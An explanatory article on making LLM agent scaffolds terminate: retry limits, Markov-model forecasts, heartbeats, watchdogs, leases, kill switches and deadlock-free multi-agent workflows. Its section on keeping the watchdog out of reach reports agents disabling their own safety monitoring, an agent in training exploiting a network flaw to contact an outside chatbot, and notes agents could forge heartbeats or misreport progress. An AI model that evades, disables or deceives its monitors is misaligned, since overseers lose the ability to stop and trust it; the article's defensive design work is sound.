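The constant rate is a good approximation for the first few attempts, but it is badly wrong about whether the agent eventually finishes, which is what a guarantee would cover. Under a constant rate, the agent would finish with probability 1, after an average of 5.6 attempts. In fact, one run in ten never finishes, so the true average without a limit on attempts is infinite.

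The same calculation can help a developer choose a limit on attempts. If an attempt costs $1 and a repair is worth $8, another attempt is worth making only while its chance of success is above 12.5%. The chance is 13.1% after seven failures and 12.0% after eight, so the scaffold should give up after the eighth. This limit depends on the share of impossible tasks, which a developer can only estimate from earlier runs. Those runs must include enough repeated attempts at the same task, because with one attempt per task the developer can't tell hard tasks from impossible ones.

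### Learning the probabilities from recorded runs

A model checker can compute the exact chance of finishing if someone supplies all the probabilities. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* does this for small tasks such as crossing a frozen lake, where the task description gives the chance of slipping. But nobody can specify the chance that an edit fixes a bug. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes an explicit model as infeasible for agents because natural language gives them practically infinitely many states. Its method runs the agent repeatedly before release and applies statistics to the results. This can show how often an agent fails, but not how much progress a particular run is making.

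*AgentGuard* instead learns a simplified model while the agent works. A developer groups the agent's situations into a few states, such as "collecting information" and "trying to fix the bug". Every tool call becomes a transition between states, and the system counts how often each transition occurs. The result is a Markov decision process, which lists the tools available in each state and the probability of each outcome. After each update, the Storm model checker computes the highest probability of success that any choice of tools could achieve and the lowest expected number of cycles until the end. Koohestani suggests that a very high expected number of cycles indicates a loop and could justify ending the run.

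Both forecasts are optimistic because they assume the agent chooses the best tools. A low probability of success is therefore more informative than a high one. Koohestani showed that the system can be attached to RepairAgent, an existing bug-fixing agent with 14 tools, but did not measure how accurate its forecasts were.

For example, suppose a simple chain is estimated from records of 200 turns that started with failing tests, of which 20 led to Solved, 4 led to GaveUp and 176 left the tests failing. The estimated chance of eventually reaching Solved is 20/(20 + 4), or about 83%, and the expected number of turns until the run ends is 200/24, or about 8.3. If no recorded run had given up, the forecast for Solved would have been 100%, because an outcome that never appears in the records gets a probability of zero.

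The forecast is also the same on turn 2 and turn 50. In a Markov model, what happens next depends only on the current state, and "tests failing" doesn't include how many attempts have already failed. With the mixture of possible and impossible tasks above, and a limit of ten attempts, about 16% of recorded attempts would succeed. The chain would still predict 16% after nine failures, when the true figure is 11%. Adding the number of failed attempts to the state would fix this, but there would be more states and fewer records for each.

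*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of states. It learns a decision tree from recorded runs, with questions such as whether the agent has written any files or passed a certain number of iterations. It selects the questions that best predict which tool the agent will use next, which may not be the ones that best predict success. If an agent uses the same tools on possible and impossible tasks, this criterion gives no basis for separating early attempts from late ones.

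*TriCEGAR* also looks for unusual runs by multiplying the probabilities of all their steps. In a test with an agent that reads and writes files, Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 normal records and 1,000 with deliberate anomalies. The system detected runs with an abnormal length or an odd balance of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the balance. The method may also miss loops made of ordinary steps. If an agent that has just read a file rereads it with probability 0.9, then thirty rereads have a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A productive run of the same length, whose steps each had probability 0.5, would score about one in a billion, so the method would rate the loop as more normal than the productive run.

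### Forecasting trouble with ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for a monitor that predicts whether an agent will stay safe, not whether it will finish. The monitor learns a Markov chain from recorded runs before deployment. During a run, it looks up the probability of remaining safe from the current state and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

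A monitor that predicts unsafe behavior was tested on a simulated household agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Without the monitor, 40.6% of runs became unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. With a threshold of 0.9 and an immediate halt, unsafe runs fell to 2.6%, but completed tasks fell to 10.4%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 kept completion at 41.1% and left 21.4% of runs unsafe. Warning the agent worked better than halting it. At the 0.9 threshold, a message describing the predicted danger reduced unsafe runs to 14.1%, while the agent still completed 47.7% of tasks. A scaffold that forecasts failure to finish would face the same trade-off, because halting early also ends some runs that would have recovered.

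A second test used a self-driving car in a simulator. A threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, so some were too late to be useful. At 0.5 the monitor raised false alarms in 75% of safe cases, and at 0.7 in all of them.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues included deadlines in this test by adding a countdown to the chain. The countdown starts when a duty arises and leads to a violation state if it runs out. A rule such as "stop within ten seconds of a yellow light" can then be checked by calculating the probability of reaching that state. A developer could use the same construction to forecast whether the repair agent will report to its user by turn 40, though nobody has measured how well that works.

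The forecasts rest on little data. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 recorded runs for each task or driving scenario. They calculate that keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for a single property of the driving model, and 530 to about 100,000 for a more general guarantee on the household agent. Even those figures hold only if the chosen states capture everything that matters about the past.

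### When the agent's behaviour changes

Records describe the agent that produced them. A new language model, a reworded prompt or a changed tool can alter every probability in the chain. *ProbGuard* doesn't update its chain during runs, so its forecasts would continue to describe the old agent. *AgentGuard* updates continuously, but old records can outweigh new ones. Suppose a step succeeded in 900 of 1,000 recorded cases and its true success rate then drops to 50%. If the system counts all cases equally, its estimate will still be about 86% after 100 new cases and will take 1,000 new cases to fall to 70%.

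A developer can discard old records after each change or give recent ones more weight. Both make the estimate respond faster but also make it noisier, because it relies on fewer cases. Dantas and colleagues propose clearing the context when the measured success rate drops below 0.3. This could help if a cluttered context caused the drop, but it wouldn't help with a task the agent can't solve.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval and reports the highest risk that the intervals allow. The method is for systems such as autonomous aircraft, but the idea also applies to agents. If the repair agent's chance of solving the task on a given turn is between 8% and 12%, and its chance of giving up is between 1% and 4%, its chance of eventually solving it is between 67% (8/12) and 92% (12/13).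 A cautious monitor would report 67%. This guards against estimation errors from small samples, but not against a new version of the agent whose true probabilities lie outside the intervals.

The most direct check is to compare the forecasts with what happened. If the monitor gave 100 separate runs an 80% chance of finishing, about 80 of them should have finished, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than eight. If only 60 finished, the developer should stop relying on the forecasts until the monitor has learned from new runs.

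## How can a supervisor tell a stalled agent from a slow one?

A supervisor, the person or program responsible for keeping an agent running, cannot forecast a stalled agent's progress because forecasts need new turns and the agent produces none. If nothing limits how long a model call or a tool can take, no amount of silence proves that the agent has stopped for good. Supervisors therefore pick a time limit, accept that it will sometimes be wrong, and try to limit the harm when it is.

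### What silence shows

Suppose the repair agent starts its test suite and its supervisor receives no messages for ten minutes. The machine may have lost power, or the suite may be slow and finish in the eleventh minute. The supervisor has the same information in both cases, so any rule it follows must treat them alike. A rule that declares the agent dead after ten minutes is wrong if the suite is slow. A one-hour limit makes the same mistake with a suite that takes 61 minutes, and a rule without a limit never detects the power loss.

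*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) assumes that processes (running programs) cannot tell a dead process from a slow one. People often attribute this difficulty to the paper's theorem, but the theorem is about consensus, in which several processes must agree on a value.

In that model, two or more deterministic processes each start with a 0 or a 1 and exchange messages. The network eventually delivers every message exactly once, but there is no limit on how long delivery takes or how slowly a process runs. The processes have no synchronized clocks and cannot detect that another process has stopped. A protocol is partially correct if no two processes decide on different values and both 0 and 1 are possible outcomes. The theorem is that every partially correct protocol has a run in which at most one process stops, every message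 to the others arrives, and no process ever decides.

The proof follows states in which both outcomes are still possible, which can be called open.

1. Some starting state is open. Otherwise each start would have a fixed outcome, and two starts that differ only in one process's input would lead to different decisions. But the protocol must also finish if that process is silent from the beginning. The others then can't know its input, so they decide the same way in both cases, which is a contradiction.
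2. From an open state, the network can always deliver any given waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the state open. If it couldn't, the outcome would at some point hinge on the order of two events at a single process. If that process fell silent just then, the others would have to decide without knowing the order.
3. Repeating the second step delivers every message in turn and never produces a decision.

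No process stops at all in the run this constructs. The protocol fails to terminate merely because it has to allow for a crash.

A supervisor that decides alone about one agent isn't solving consensus, so the theorem's assumption applies to it but the conclusion doesn't. The theorem does apply if three copies of a supervisor must agree on which of them takes over a run, using a deterministic protocol without timing assumptions. Fischer and colleagues called for models with realistic timing or for weaker requirements, such as termination with probability 1, without concluding that the problem is hopeless in practice.

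### Failure detectors

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, put the guesswork into a separate component with stated properties. A failure detector gives each process a list of the others that it currently suspects of having crashed. The list can be wrong, and it can change. Two kinds of property describe how good it is:

- **Completeness.** Every process that crashes eventually goes on the list and stays there.
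- **Accuracy.** The detector makes only limited mistakes about live processes. Under strong accuracy, no process is on the list before it crashes. Under eventual strong accuracy, there may be any number of false suspicions at first, but after some point there are none.

Either property is easy to satisfy alone, because a detector that always suspects every agent is complete and one that never suspects any is accurate.

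In a detector described by Chandra and Toueg, every process regularly sends the others a message that it is alive. If process p doesn't hear from q within its current time limit for q, it adds q to its list of suspects. If a message from q arrives later, p removes q from the list and lengthens the limit. Chandra and Toueg proved that this detector is complete and eventually stops making mistakes, provided that from some point on there are bounds on message delays and relative speeds. The processes don't need to know the bounds or when they begin to hold, because each false suspicion lengthens the limit until it exceeds the true bound.

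Without bounds on message delay and processing speed, a failure detector may keep reporting slow processes as crashed forever. Chandra and Toueg designed their consensus algorithms to preserve safety despite these mistakes, which can prevent a decision (a loss of liveness) but cannot lead to two different ones.

A supervisor can't copy this scheme if it kills the agent as soon as the limit expires. A dead agent sends no late message, so the supervisor never learns that it was wrong and never lengthens the limit. Isis, an older system, also forced suspected processes to crash. Since each mistake removed a working process, Isis needed very long limits, more than ten seconds at the time according to Chandra and Toueg. Their own detector could use limits closer to the average delay, because a false suspicion only slowed things down.

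A scaffold can get some of the same benefit by using two time limits. For example, it might mark the repair agent as suspect after five minutes of silence and kill it after twenty. Each time an agent recovers between the two limits, it shows that five minutes was too short for that kind of work. The longer limit still needs a maximum, because if it kept growing, the scaffold could eventually no longer guarantee the user an answer by any deadline.

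### Heartbeat, timeout, kill, restart

A watchdog is a separate component that acts when an expected signal does not arrive in time. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for such signals. It is a first draft without measurements, but its rules are unusually specific. A watchdog for the repair agent could use them as follows.

1. **Heartbeat.** The scaffold declares an interval, which the protocol limits to between 1 and 300 seconds, and sends a short message at least that often. With an interval of ten seconds, any other message from the scaffold also counts as a heartbeat.
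2. **Timeout.** After 2.5 intervals without a message, here 25 seconds, the watchdog marks the agent as unreachable. This allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay.
3. **Check.** The watchdog may send one request to an address the agent has given. An answer suggests that only the reporting has failed, so killing the agent would be a mistake.
4. **Kill.** The watchdog stops the scaffold and everything it has started.
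5. **Restart.** The watchdog starts a new process from the last saved state, or reports to the user that it has given up.

The protocol covers the signals and leaves the last two steps to whoever runs the system. One reason not to kill the agent immediately is that the short limit in step 2 produces false alarms. If the agent sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the network loses 1% of them independently, it loses two in a row about 0.86 times a day. Waiting for a third missed heartbeat reduces this to about once in four months and delays detection by only ten seconds.

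*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes an agent that helped run a camera photographing developing fruit flies, with no watchdog to detect a stall. An unsupervised loop fetched the pictures through a live-stream service, which someone stopped while working on a dashboard. Nothing restarted the loop, and the experiment lost 51 hours of pictures before anyone noticed. The researchers then added a separately supervised capture service, a stall check and an external heartbeat that did not depend on the language model. If the scheduled message that the camera is working doesn't arrive, a person knows to check the camera. In a later 26-day run, capture continued even though the agent was logged out for 11 days.

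That run stored about 3,580 frames, or one every ten and a half minutes. At that rate, a watchdog set to raise an alarm after three missing frames would have done so in about half an hour instead of 51 hours.

### Running is not the same as getting somewhere

A heartbeat shows that the code sending it is still running. If the scaffold sends heartbeats from a separate thread, which runs alongside the main loop, they continue even while the main loop waits forever for a model reply. Gosmar and colleagues therefore recommend sending them from the main loop. The scaffold then has to wait for tools without blocking that loop, or an eight-minute test suite would stop the heartbeats and look like a crash.

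Their protocol also has an optional progress counter, which rises whenever the agent completes a model or tool call or sends a message. If a task is supposed to be under way and the counter hasn't moved for a period the agent declared in advance, the server marks the agent as stalled. Tasks that are waiting for a user's approval or for another agent are exempt. This avoids false alarms when a user is away, but the server also misses a subagent's request that will never get a reply. The protocol also offers a maximum duration for each task, which would catch that.

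The counter measures activity, so it rises just as fast when an agent repeats steps without making progress. It would have shown high activity for the Codex client that made about 25,660 calls without producing an image. To detect that kind of failure, the watchdog needs a signal tied to finished work.

| Signal from the repair agent | What its absence reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat from a separate thread | The process or its machine is down, or the network is | A main loop that has frozen |
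| Heartbeat from the main loop | The main loop has frozen | A tool that never returns, if the loop keeps sending heartbeats while it waits |
| Count of completed calls | A model call or tool call hangs | Endless edits that fix nothing |
| New record for passing tests | The repair isn't advancing | Deleted tests, unless the scaffold protects them |

Signals further down the table give more information about the task but come less often, so they need longer limits. An agent may reasonably take an hour to fix its first test, but an hour without a heartbeat is far too long. A watchdog can use several limits at once, for example 25 seconds for the heartbeat, 20 minutes for a completed call and two hours for a new record. The response should also depend on which limit is exceeded. A missing heartbeat justifies a restart, but restarting from the same saved state may not help an agent that has misunderstood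 the bug.

### Choosing the time limit

A time limit that healthy calls rarely exceed can still end many long agent runs. Suppose that 1% of healthy test runs take longer than the limit, and that the watchdog kills the agent whenever this happens. If the agent runs its tests 100 times and the test times are independent, the probability that all of them finish in time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The watchdog therefore kills a healthy agent with a probability of about 63%. The table gives this probability for other cases, under the same assumption.

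| Healthy test runs that exceed the limit | Agent tests 10 times | Agent tests 100 times | Agent tests 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If an agent runs tests 100 times, a developer who wants to keep the risk of killing any healthy run at 1% needs a time limit that only one healthy run in 10,000 exceeds. Few developers have enough records to find that limit, because they would expect only one run that slow among 10,000 healthy ones. Records made under an older, shorter limit are misleading because they don't show how long the killed runs would have taken.

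Real test times are rarely independent. If an overloaded machine slows all of one agent's tests and no other agent's, the same 1% average might affect only one agent in a hundred. The 63% therefore illustrates the risk in long runs but does not predict the actual rate.

Waiting longer often adds little delay on average. Suppose one call in 1,000 really hangs. A run with 100 calls has 0.1 hung calls on average, so raising the time limit per call from 10 minutes to 60 adds an average of 0.1 × 50 = 5 minutes to the run. Avoiding most false kills is worth that delay, unless the user needs an answer within the hour.

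The scaffold can also limit the damage from a false alarm by killing only the test command and returning "timed out" to the model, which loses one test run rather than the whole repair. It can then retry the command once. If the two run times are independent, the chance that both attempts exceed the limit is 0.01², which reduces the risk over 100 tests from 63% to 1%. Retrying doesn't help if the suite is slow because the repository is large.

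### Leases

A false alarm does more damage if the old agent is still running when the supervisor starts a replacement. If a network fault cut off the repair agent's heartbeats but left its access to the repository intact, two agents would edit the same files. The supervisor can't prevent this by sending a kill order, because the order may not get through either.

A lease solves the problem by giving the agent authority for a limited time. The agent has to stop acting when the lease runs out unless the supervisor has renewed it, so the safe outcome doesn't depend on a message arriving. The supervisor grants a lease to a replacement only after the old one must have expired.

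The two sides must not disagree about when that is. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), which describes supervision for agents on large computing clusters, has each machine work out its own expiry time as

time it sent the heartbeat + length of the lease − safety margin.

Suppose the machine sends a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and receives a 60-second lease at 12:00:04. It counts the lease from when it sent the heartbeat, so with a five-second margin it stops at 12:00:55. The supervisor can't have received the heartbeat before 12:00:00, so if it counts 60 seconds from receipt, it won't reassign the work before 12:01:00. This works even if the two clocks show different times, as long as they run at nearly the same speed.

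A program can still check its lease, freeze for a minute and then act, by which time the lease may have expired, so the receiver should check the lease too. In *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, a root agent rejects any command with an expired lease or an outdated view of the house. The sender must then fetch the current state and ask for new authority. If an agent fails halfway through a routine, the system closes the confirmed steps and reissues an unfinished step only under a new lease, to a live agent that can do it. Otherwise it leaves the step for a later attempt or a human.

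Leases have a price in liveness. If the supervisor itself goes down, nobody renews anything, and every healthy agent stops within a minute.

### Restart limits and circuit breakers

Like a retry, a restart helps only if the cause of the failure was temporary. A malformed file that the repair agent reads on its first turn will crash it every time. Programmers in Erlang, a language developed for telephone exchanges, have long handled this with supervisors that count restarts. By default, an Erlang supervisor allows one restart in any five seconds. If a second is needed within that time, the supervisor stops all the processes under it and then itself, which passes the problem to the supervisor one level up. If the top supervisor also stops, the application ends.

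A limit of one restart in five seconds stops a fast restart loop but not a slow one. An agent that spends $2 and then crashes every ten minutes stays far below that limit, yet it would restart 144 times a day at a cost of $288. If the agent has a task to finish, the scaffold also needs to limit total restarts and save the restart count with the run, as it does with the turn counter.

*Wactorz* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes small agents for networked devices. The system deliberately sets no limit on how many times a crashed agent is restarted. After several crashes in a row, its supervisor waits minutes, and eventually up to an hour, before the next restart. The paper argues that an outage elsewhere usually ends, while an agent that is no longer restarted stays down until somebody notices. The exception is an agent whose code doesn't compile, which the system reports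 to the user because waiting can't fix it. This policy suits a service that should never finish, but an agent that can't recover will keep restarting indefinitely, about 24 times a day once the wait reaches an hour.

A circuit breaker does a similar job for a tool or service that many agents share. It starts closed and lets calls through. After, say, five failures in a row, it opens, and for the next minute every call gets an immediate error without reaching the service. Then it lets one trial call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes again, and if not, it stays open for another minute. If 50 agents each retry every ten seconds, a shared breaker cuts the calls reaching a broken service from 300 a minute to one.

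The circuit breaker protects the service better than it protects the agent's budget. A model that gets an immediate error may request the same tool again at once, and each request uses another model call. The scaffold should remove the tool from the model's list while the breaker is open, or pause the run. The breaker can alternate forever between waiting and retrying, so it doesn't guarantee termination.

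### Resuming without repeating

The simplest way to let a restarted agent resume its work is to save a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state, after each turn. Durable execution systems such as Temporal, DBOS and Restate go further by recording every external call in a history (*Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows*, 2026). After a crash, they run the program again from the beginning but take the results of completed calls from the history.

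Replaying from the history solves a problem peculiar to agents, whose models may reply differently the next time. If the repair agent crashes on turn five, the replay reads the first four model replies from the history, which avoids paying for them again and keeps the agent on the same path. However, the program has to issue the same calls in the same order, because these systems match a recorded call by its position. If a model wrote the program and revises it after the crash, a new call near the top shifts the position of every call below it. A developer can declare the revised version compatible, but the system can't check that.

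Neither method helps if the scaffold crashes after an action but before recording it. If a payment service takes the money and the scaffold crashes before storing the result, the history doesn't show whether the payment went through. As with the financial planner's lost confirmation, retrying may make the payment twice, but skipping the call means no payment is made if the first request never arrived.

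The usual remedy is to make the action idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Replacing a file's contents with a given text is idempotent by nature. Adding a line to the file, sending an email and paying an invoice are not. A payment service can make payments idempotent with a key:

1. The scaffold generates a unique key for the payment and saves it before making the call.
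2. It sends the key along with the request.
3. The service pays and stores the key together with the result.
4. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result and pays nothing.

The scaffold has to create the key, because a model that rewrites the request may generate a new one. The scaffold should reuse the saved amount and recipient for the same reason. The service must store the key for longer than the longest possible restart delay, or a late retry will repeat the payment.

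Some tools accept no keys. *LoopSkill* (2026), a control system for coding agents, never treats a missing response as proof that nothing happened. It looks up the original request in its saved state and checks what that request has done so far, instead of automatically sending a replacement. This prevents duplicate work, but if the outside state is still ambiguous after a limited number of checks, the run remains blocked. The paper acknowledges that this is a loss of liveness and can use up a short budget. Staying blocked is probably the right choice for a payment, since a person can check in a minute whether the money left the account, but if the lost output came from a test run, the scaffold should run the tests again.

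### Keeping the watchdog out of reach

An agent that can run commands can stop other programs on its machine, even without intending harm. A repair agent that finds a network port occupied might end every process using it, including the watchdog. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

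The watchdog should therefore run under a different account, preferably on a different machine, with credentials that the agent never sees. The agent should also be unable to forge the evidence that the watchdog uses. If the heartbeat is just a line in a file, the agent can write that line itself. In the design for computing clusters, the machine's hardware signs each heartbeat, which contains a number that always increases, so the watchdog can reject copies of old heartbeats. The watchdog should count completed calls from the model provider's or the scaffold's records, because the agent's account of its progress may be wrong.

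Killing the scaffold isn't enough to stop the work. On most operating systems, the programs that a process has started can outlive it, so a test server or a background script may keep running. Putting the whole agent in a container, an isolated environment that the system can shut down as a unit, takes care of local processes. Remote jobs need more work:

1. The watchdog first revokes the agent's credentials, so that nothing can start new jobs while it is stopping the old ones.
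2. It shuts down the container.
3. It asks each cloud provider for every server and job that carries the run's label, and cancels them.
4. It repeats the search until it finds nothing.

The third step works only if the scaffold attaches the label when it starts a job. A list written afterwards would miss a server that the scaffold rented just before a crash. Subagents need the label too, because work can continue through a separately billed route, as it did in the ten Codex sessions.

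OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes such a halt on a very large scale, in which a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a separate account of that system, adds that it covers every research job that runs a model, and that model output also stops if the system itself goes down. It therefore has the main advantage of a lease, because work stops when the supervisor fails instead of continuing unsupervised.

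日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, says the halt takes effect in the layer that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher's program has a stop function. The report attributes the 35-second delay to caching, in which the system briefly reuses a recent permission check, and says OpenAI is working to remove the delay. Stopping the output prevents the model from making new decisions, but by itself it doesn't end a command that is already running or shut down a server that the agent has rented.

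The 35 seconds also start only when somebody gives the order. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for roughly another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A developer who promises to halt an agent within a stated time has to include the time needed to detect the problem and decide to stop. If the decision waits for a person, it has no time limit unless the watchdog stops the agent when nobody answers.

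## Can a team of agents avoid deadlock and know when it is done?

A team of agents can get stuck even if each agent works correctly. Two agents may deadlock, each waiting for the other's message, or they may keep handing a task back and forth. Developers can rule out deadlock by writing one program for the whole team and deriving each agent's part from it, but this does not guarantee that the team stops. Even when every agent is idle, the team may not be finished, because a message still on its way can put an agent back to work.

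### Waiting in a circle

A wait-for graph has a node for each agent and an arrow from A to B whenever A cannot continue until B replies. In the earlier example, the repair agent waits for a rewritten module while its subagent waits to hear which interface to keep, so their two arrows form a cycle. If each agent waits for one particular reply, the agents on a cycle can never continue. If an agent can continue after a reply from any one of several others, a cycle does not necessarily mean deadlock, because an agent outside the cycle may still reply.

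The subagent's question reaches the repair agent, but the repair agent can't answer it. *Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection* (2025) explains that a service awaiting a response can still queue incoming messages, but can't send anything until that response arrives. In one of the paper's examples, a server deadlocks by calling itself indirectly through a proxy. In another, several parallel queries may deadlock depending on the order they arrive in, so a test can easily miss the problem.

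Agents can also wait for shared resources, such as file locks. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the Dining Philosophers, a classic puzzle in which five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if everyone picks up the left fork first, nobody can eat. When all five acted at once without exchanging messages, deadlock occurred in 25% of episodes with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for random choices. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one round of messages before each action hardly helped, but three rounds eliminated deadlock in all 20 episodes. A prompt telling even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left also eliminated deadlock.

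These rates, from models released in 2025, probably overstate how often agents get permanently stuck. The benchmark records a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no philosopher has two, even though one of them could put a fork down on the next step. It also counts an episode as a deadlock if time runs out.

A prompt can make deadlock rarer, but a scaffold can rule it out by numbering all locks and letting an agent request only locks with higher numbers than those it already holds. A deadlock would require a cycle of agents, each waiting for a lock held by the next. Under this rule, each agent would be waiting for a higher-numbered lock than the agent before it. Following the cycle back to the first agent, its requested lock would need a number higher than its own, which is impossible.

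O'Connor's language, SPELL, uses a different method to prevent agents from waiting for each other's messages. If Alice sends Bob a message and sleeps until he answers, the message wakes Bob, and Alice wakes if Bob goes to sleep. If both send such messages at the same moment, both end up awake. This prevents the deadlock but not a livelock, because both can then send the same question again. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a similar problem with robots that each retreat to let the other pass. It also describes repairs that reverse an arrow in the wait-for graph but cause another deadlock, which leads back to the first.

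### Handing a task back and forth

An agent that hands off a task stops working on it. Suppose a coding agent decides that a failing test is wrong and hands the task to a testing agent, which decides that the test is right and hands the task back. Each decision may be reasonable, but the agents can repeat them forever. Neither is waiting for a reply, so the wait-for graph has no arrows and a deadlock detector would find nothing.

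A developer can check for endless handoffs by drawing a handoff graph, with an arrow from A to B if agent A is allowed to hand tasks to agent B. A cycle in this graph means that endless handoffs are possible, whereas a cycle in a wait-for graph means that agents are already stuck. If the handoff graph has no cycles, a task in a team of n agents can change hands at most n − 1 times. Docker's agent software similarly rejects delegation cycles and allows at most ten nested delegations.

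Banning cycles also prevents some useful behaviour, such as a reviewer returning a patch for revision. A less restrictive scaffold could allow each task, say, six handoffs before ending the run or asking a human. The scaffold has to keep the count with the task so that a handoff doesn't reset it.

### One workflow for the whole team

In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak prevent circular waiting by having developers write a single global workflow. A message sequence chart shows one run of a team, with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. A workflow describes a set of such charts and consists of messages, local actions, branches and loops. An action can be a model call, a tool call or a human decision, and the workflow specifies only its inputs and outputs. Each branch and loop has an owner, the one participant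 that decides which way to go.

The main example has four participants:

1. The Planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs a review.
2. If it does, the Planner sends the plan to the Reviewer, a human, who sends a critique to the Orchestrator. If not, the Planner records that it skipped the review.
3. In both cases, the Planner sends the plan to the Executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the Orchestrator.
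4. The Orchestrator writes a summary based on the result and any critique.

The Planner doesn't wait for the critique, so the Executor may finish before the Reviewer. If the Orchestrator wrote its summary as soon as the Executor's result arrived, it could miss the critique, but if it always waited for one, it would wait forever whenever the Planner had skipped the review. The Executor's message is the same whether or not the Planner requested a review, so the Orchestrator has to learn from the Planner which branch it chose.

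A procedure called projection turns the workflow into one local program per participant and adds the missing messages. At each branch, the owner announces its choice to every other participant that has steps in either alternative.

| Participant | Local program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Write the plan and make the choice. Announce it to the Reviewer and the Orchestrator. Send the plan to the Reviewer or record that there is no review. Send the plan to the Executor. |
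| Reviewer | Wait for the Planner's choice. If there is a review, receive the plan, write a critique and send it to the Orchestrator. |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the Orchestrator. |
| Orchestrator | Wait for the Planner's choice. If there is a review, receive the critique. Then receive the result and write the summary. |

The Executor doesn't need an announcement because its steps don't depend on the choice. Announcements carry a reserved tag, so a participant can't confuse them with ordinary messages.

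Loops work the same way. Suppose A keeps tossing a coin until it comes up tails, and B has to take one step after each toss that comes up heads. B can't see the coin, so A has to tell B before each round whether the loop continues.

Bollig, Függer and Nowak proved two main results about projection and checked them in Lean. The first, correctness, is that deleting the announcements from a complete run of the local programs leaves a run that the workflow allows, and every run the workflow allows can arise this way. The second is that the local programs cannot deadlock. Both results hold for every workflow whose messages have matching types at both ends, so developers don't have to check each new workflow for deadlock.

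The proof is hardest where participants start the later part of a workflow at different times. For example, the Executor may be carrying out the plan before the Reviewer has opened it. The Zipper lemma shows that the team can always complete the earlier part in a way that is consistent with what some participants have already done in the later part.

The scaffold runs the local programs and the language model only supplies the results of actions, so the agents can't take their steps in the wrong order, as some did in the tests by Xia and colleagues.

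### Workflows that a model writes

A language model can also write the workflow while the system is running. It would probably struggle to write a separate program for each agent and make sure every message has a receiver in every branch. With projection, it only has to write one valid global workflow. The Python implementation, ZipperGen, checks the workflow, projects it and runs it. If the check fails, the model can use the error message to revise the workflow.

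In a small test, Bollig, Függer and Nowak asked six models to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents. One of the two inputs led to a division by zero, in which case the whole answer had to be 0. Each model had ten cases and up to eight attempts at each.

| Model | Accepted on the first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
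| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 28 accepted workflows ran to the end, but six gave a wrong answer because they set only the division to 0, not the whole result. Projection guaranteed that the calculators would not deadlock, but not that the workflow would compute the right answer. These models are old, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence about current ones.

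### What deadlock freedom leaves open

Deadlock freedom has a precise meaning in this work:

for every partial run M, there is a complete run M′ that begins with M.

The team can therefore always still finish, but it is not guaranteed to. In the notation for paths, this property resembles AG EF *ended* rather than AF *ended*.

For example, a Critic that owns a revision loop can reject every draft. The workflow is still free of deadlock, because each partial run can be extended to a complete run in which the Critic approves the next draft.

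The extension may not be possible in the real program. The mathematical model doesn't evaluate loop conditions and always lets a loop's owner leave. If a loop runs "while not done" and no step ever sets "done", the program never leaves the loop but still counts as deadlock-free. The mathematical model also treats an action, such as a model call, as a single step that the extension can include, even if the real provider never answers.

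Bollig, Függer and Nowak acknowledge that they consider only finite runs and assume that every loop ends. They also point out that the result doesn't guarantee that a scheduler treats every agent fairly.

A developer can get from deadlock freedom to termination with three further assumptions:

- **Every loop has a limit.** The owner's ordinary code enforces it.
- **Every action returns.** The scaffold can ensure this with a timeout that supplies a substitute result, such as "no critique received". It then has to discard the real critique if that arrives later.
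- **Every step that stays possible eventually happens.** The network delivers each message, and no agent stays down for good.

If every loop has a limit, a run has a maximum number of steps. Deadlock freedom ensures that an unfinished team always has a possible next step, and the other two assumptions ensure that it takes one. The number of steps left before that maximum is then a ranking function, so the run ends.

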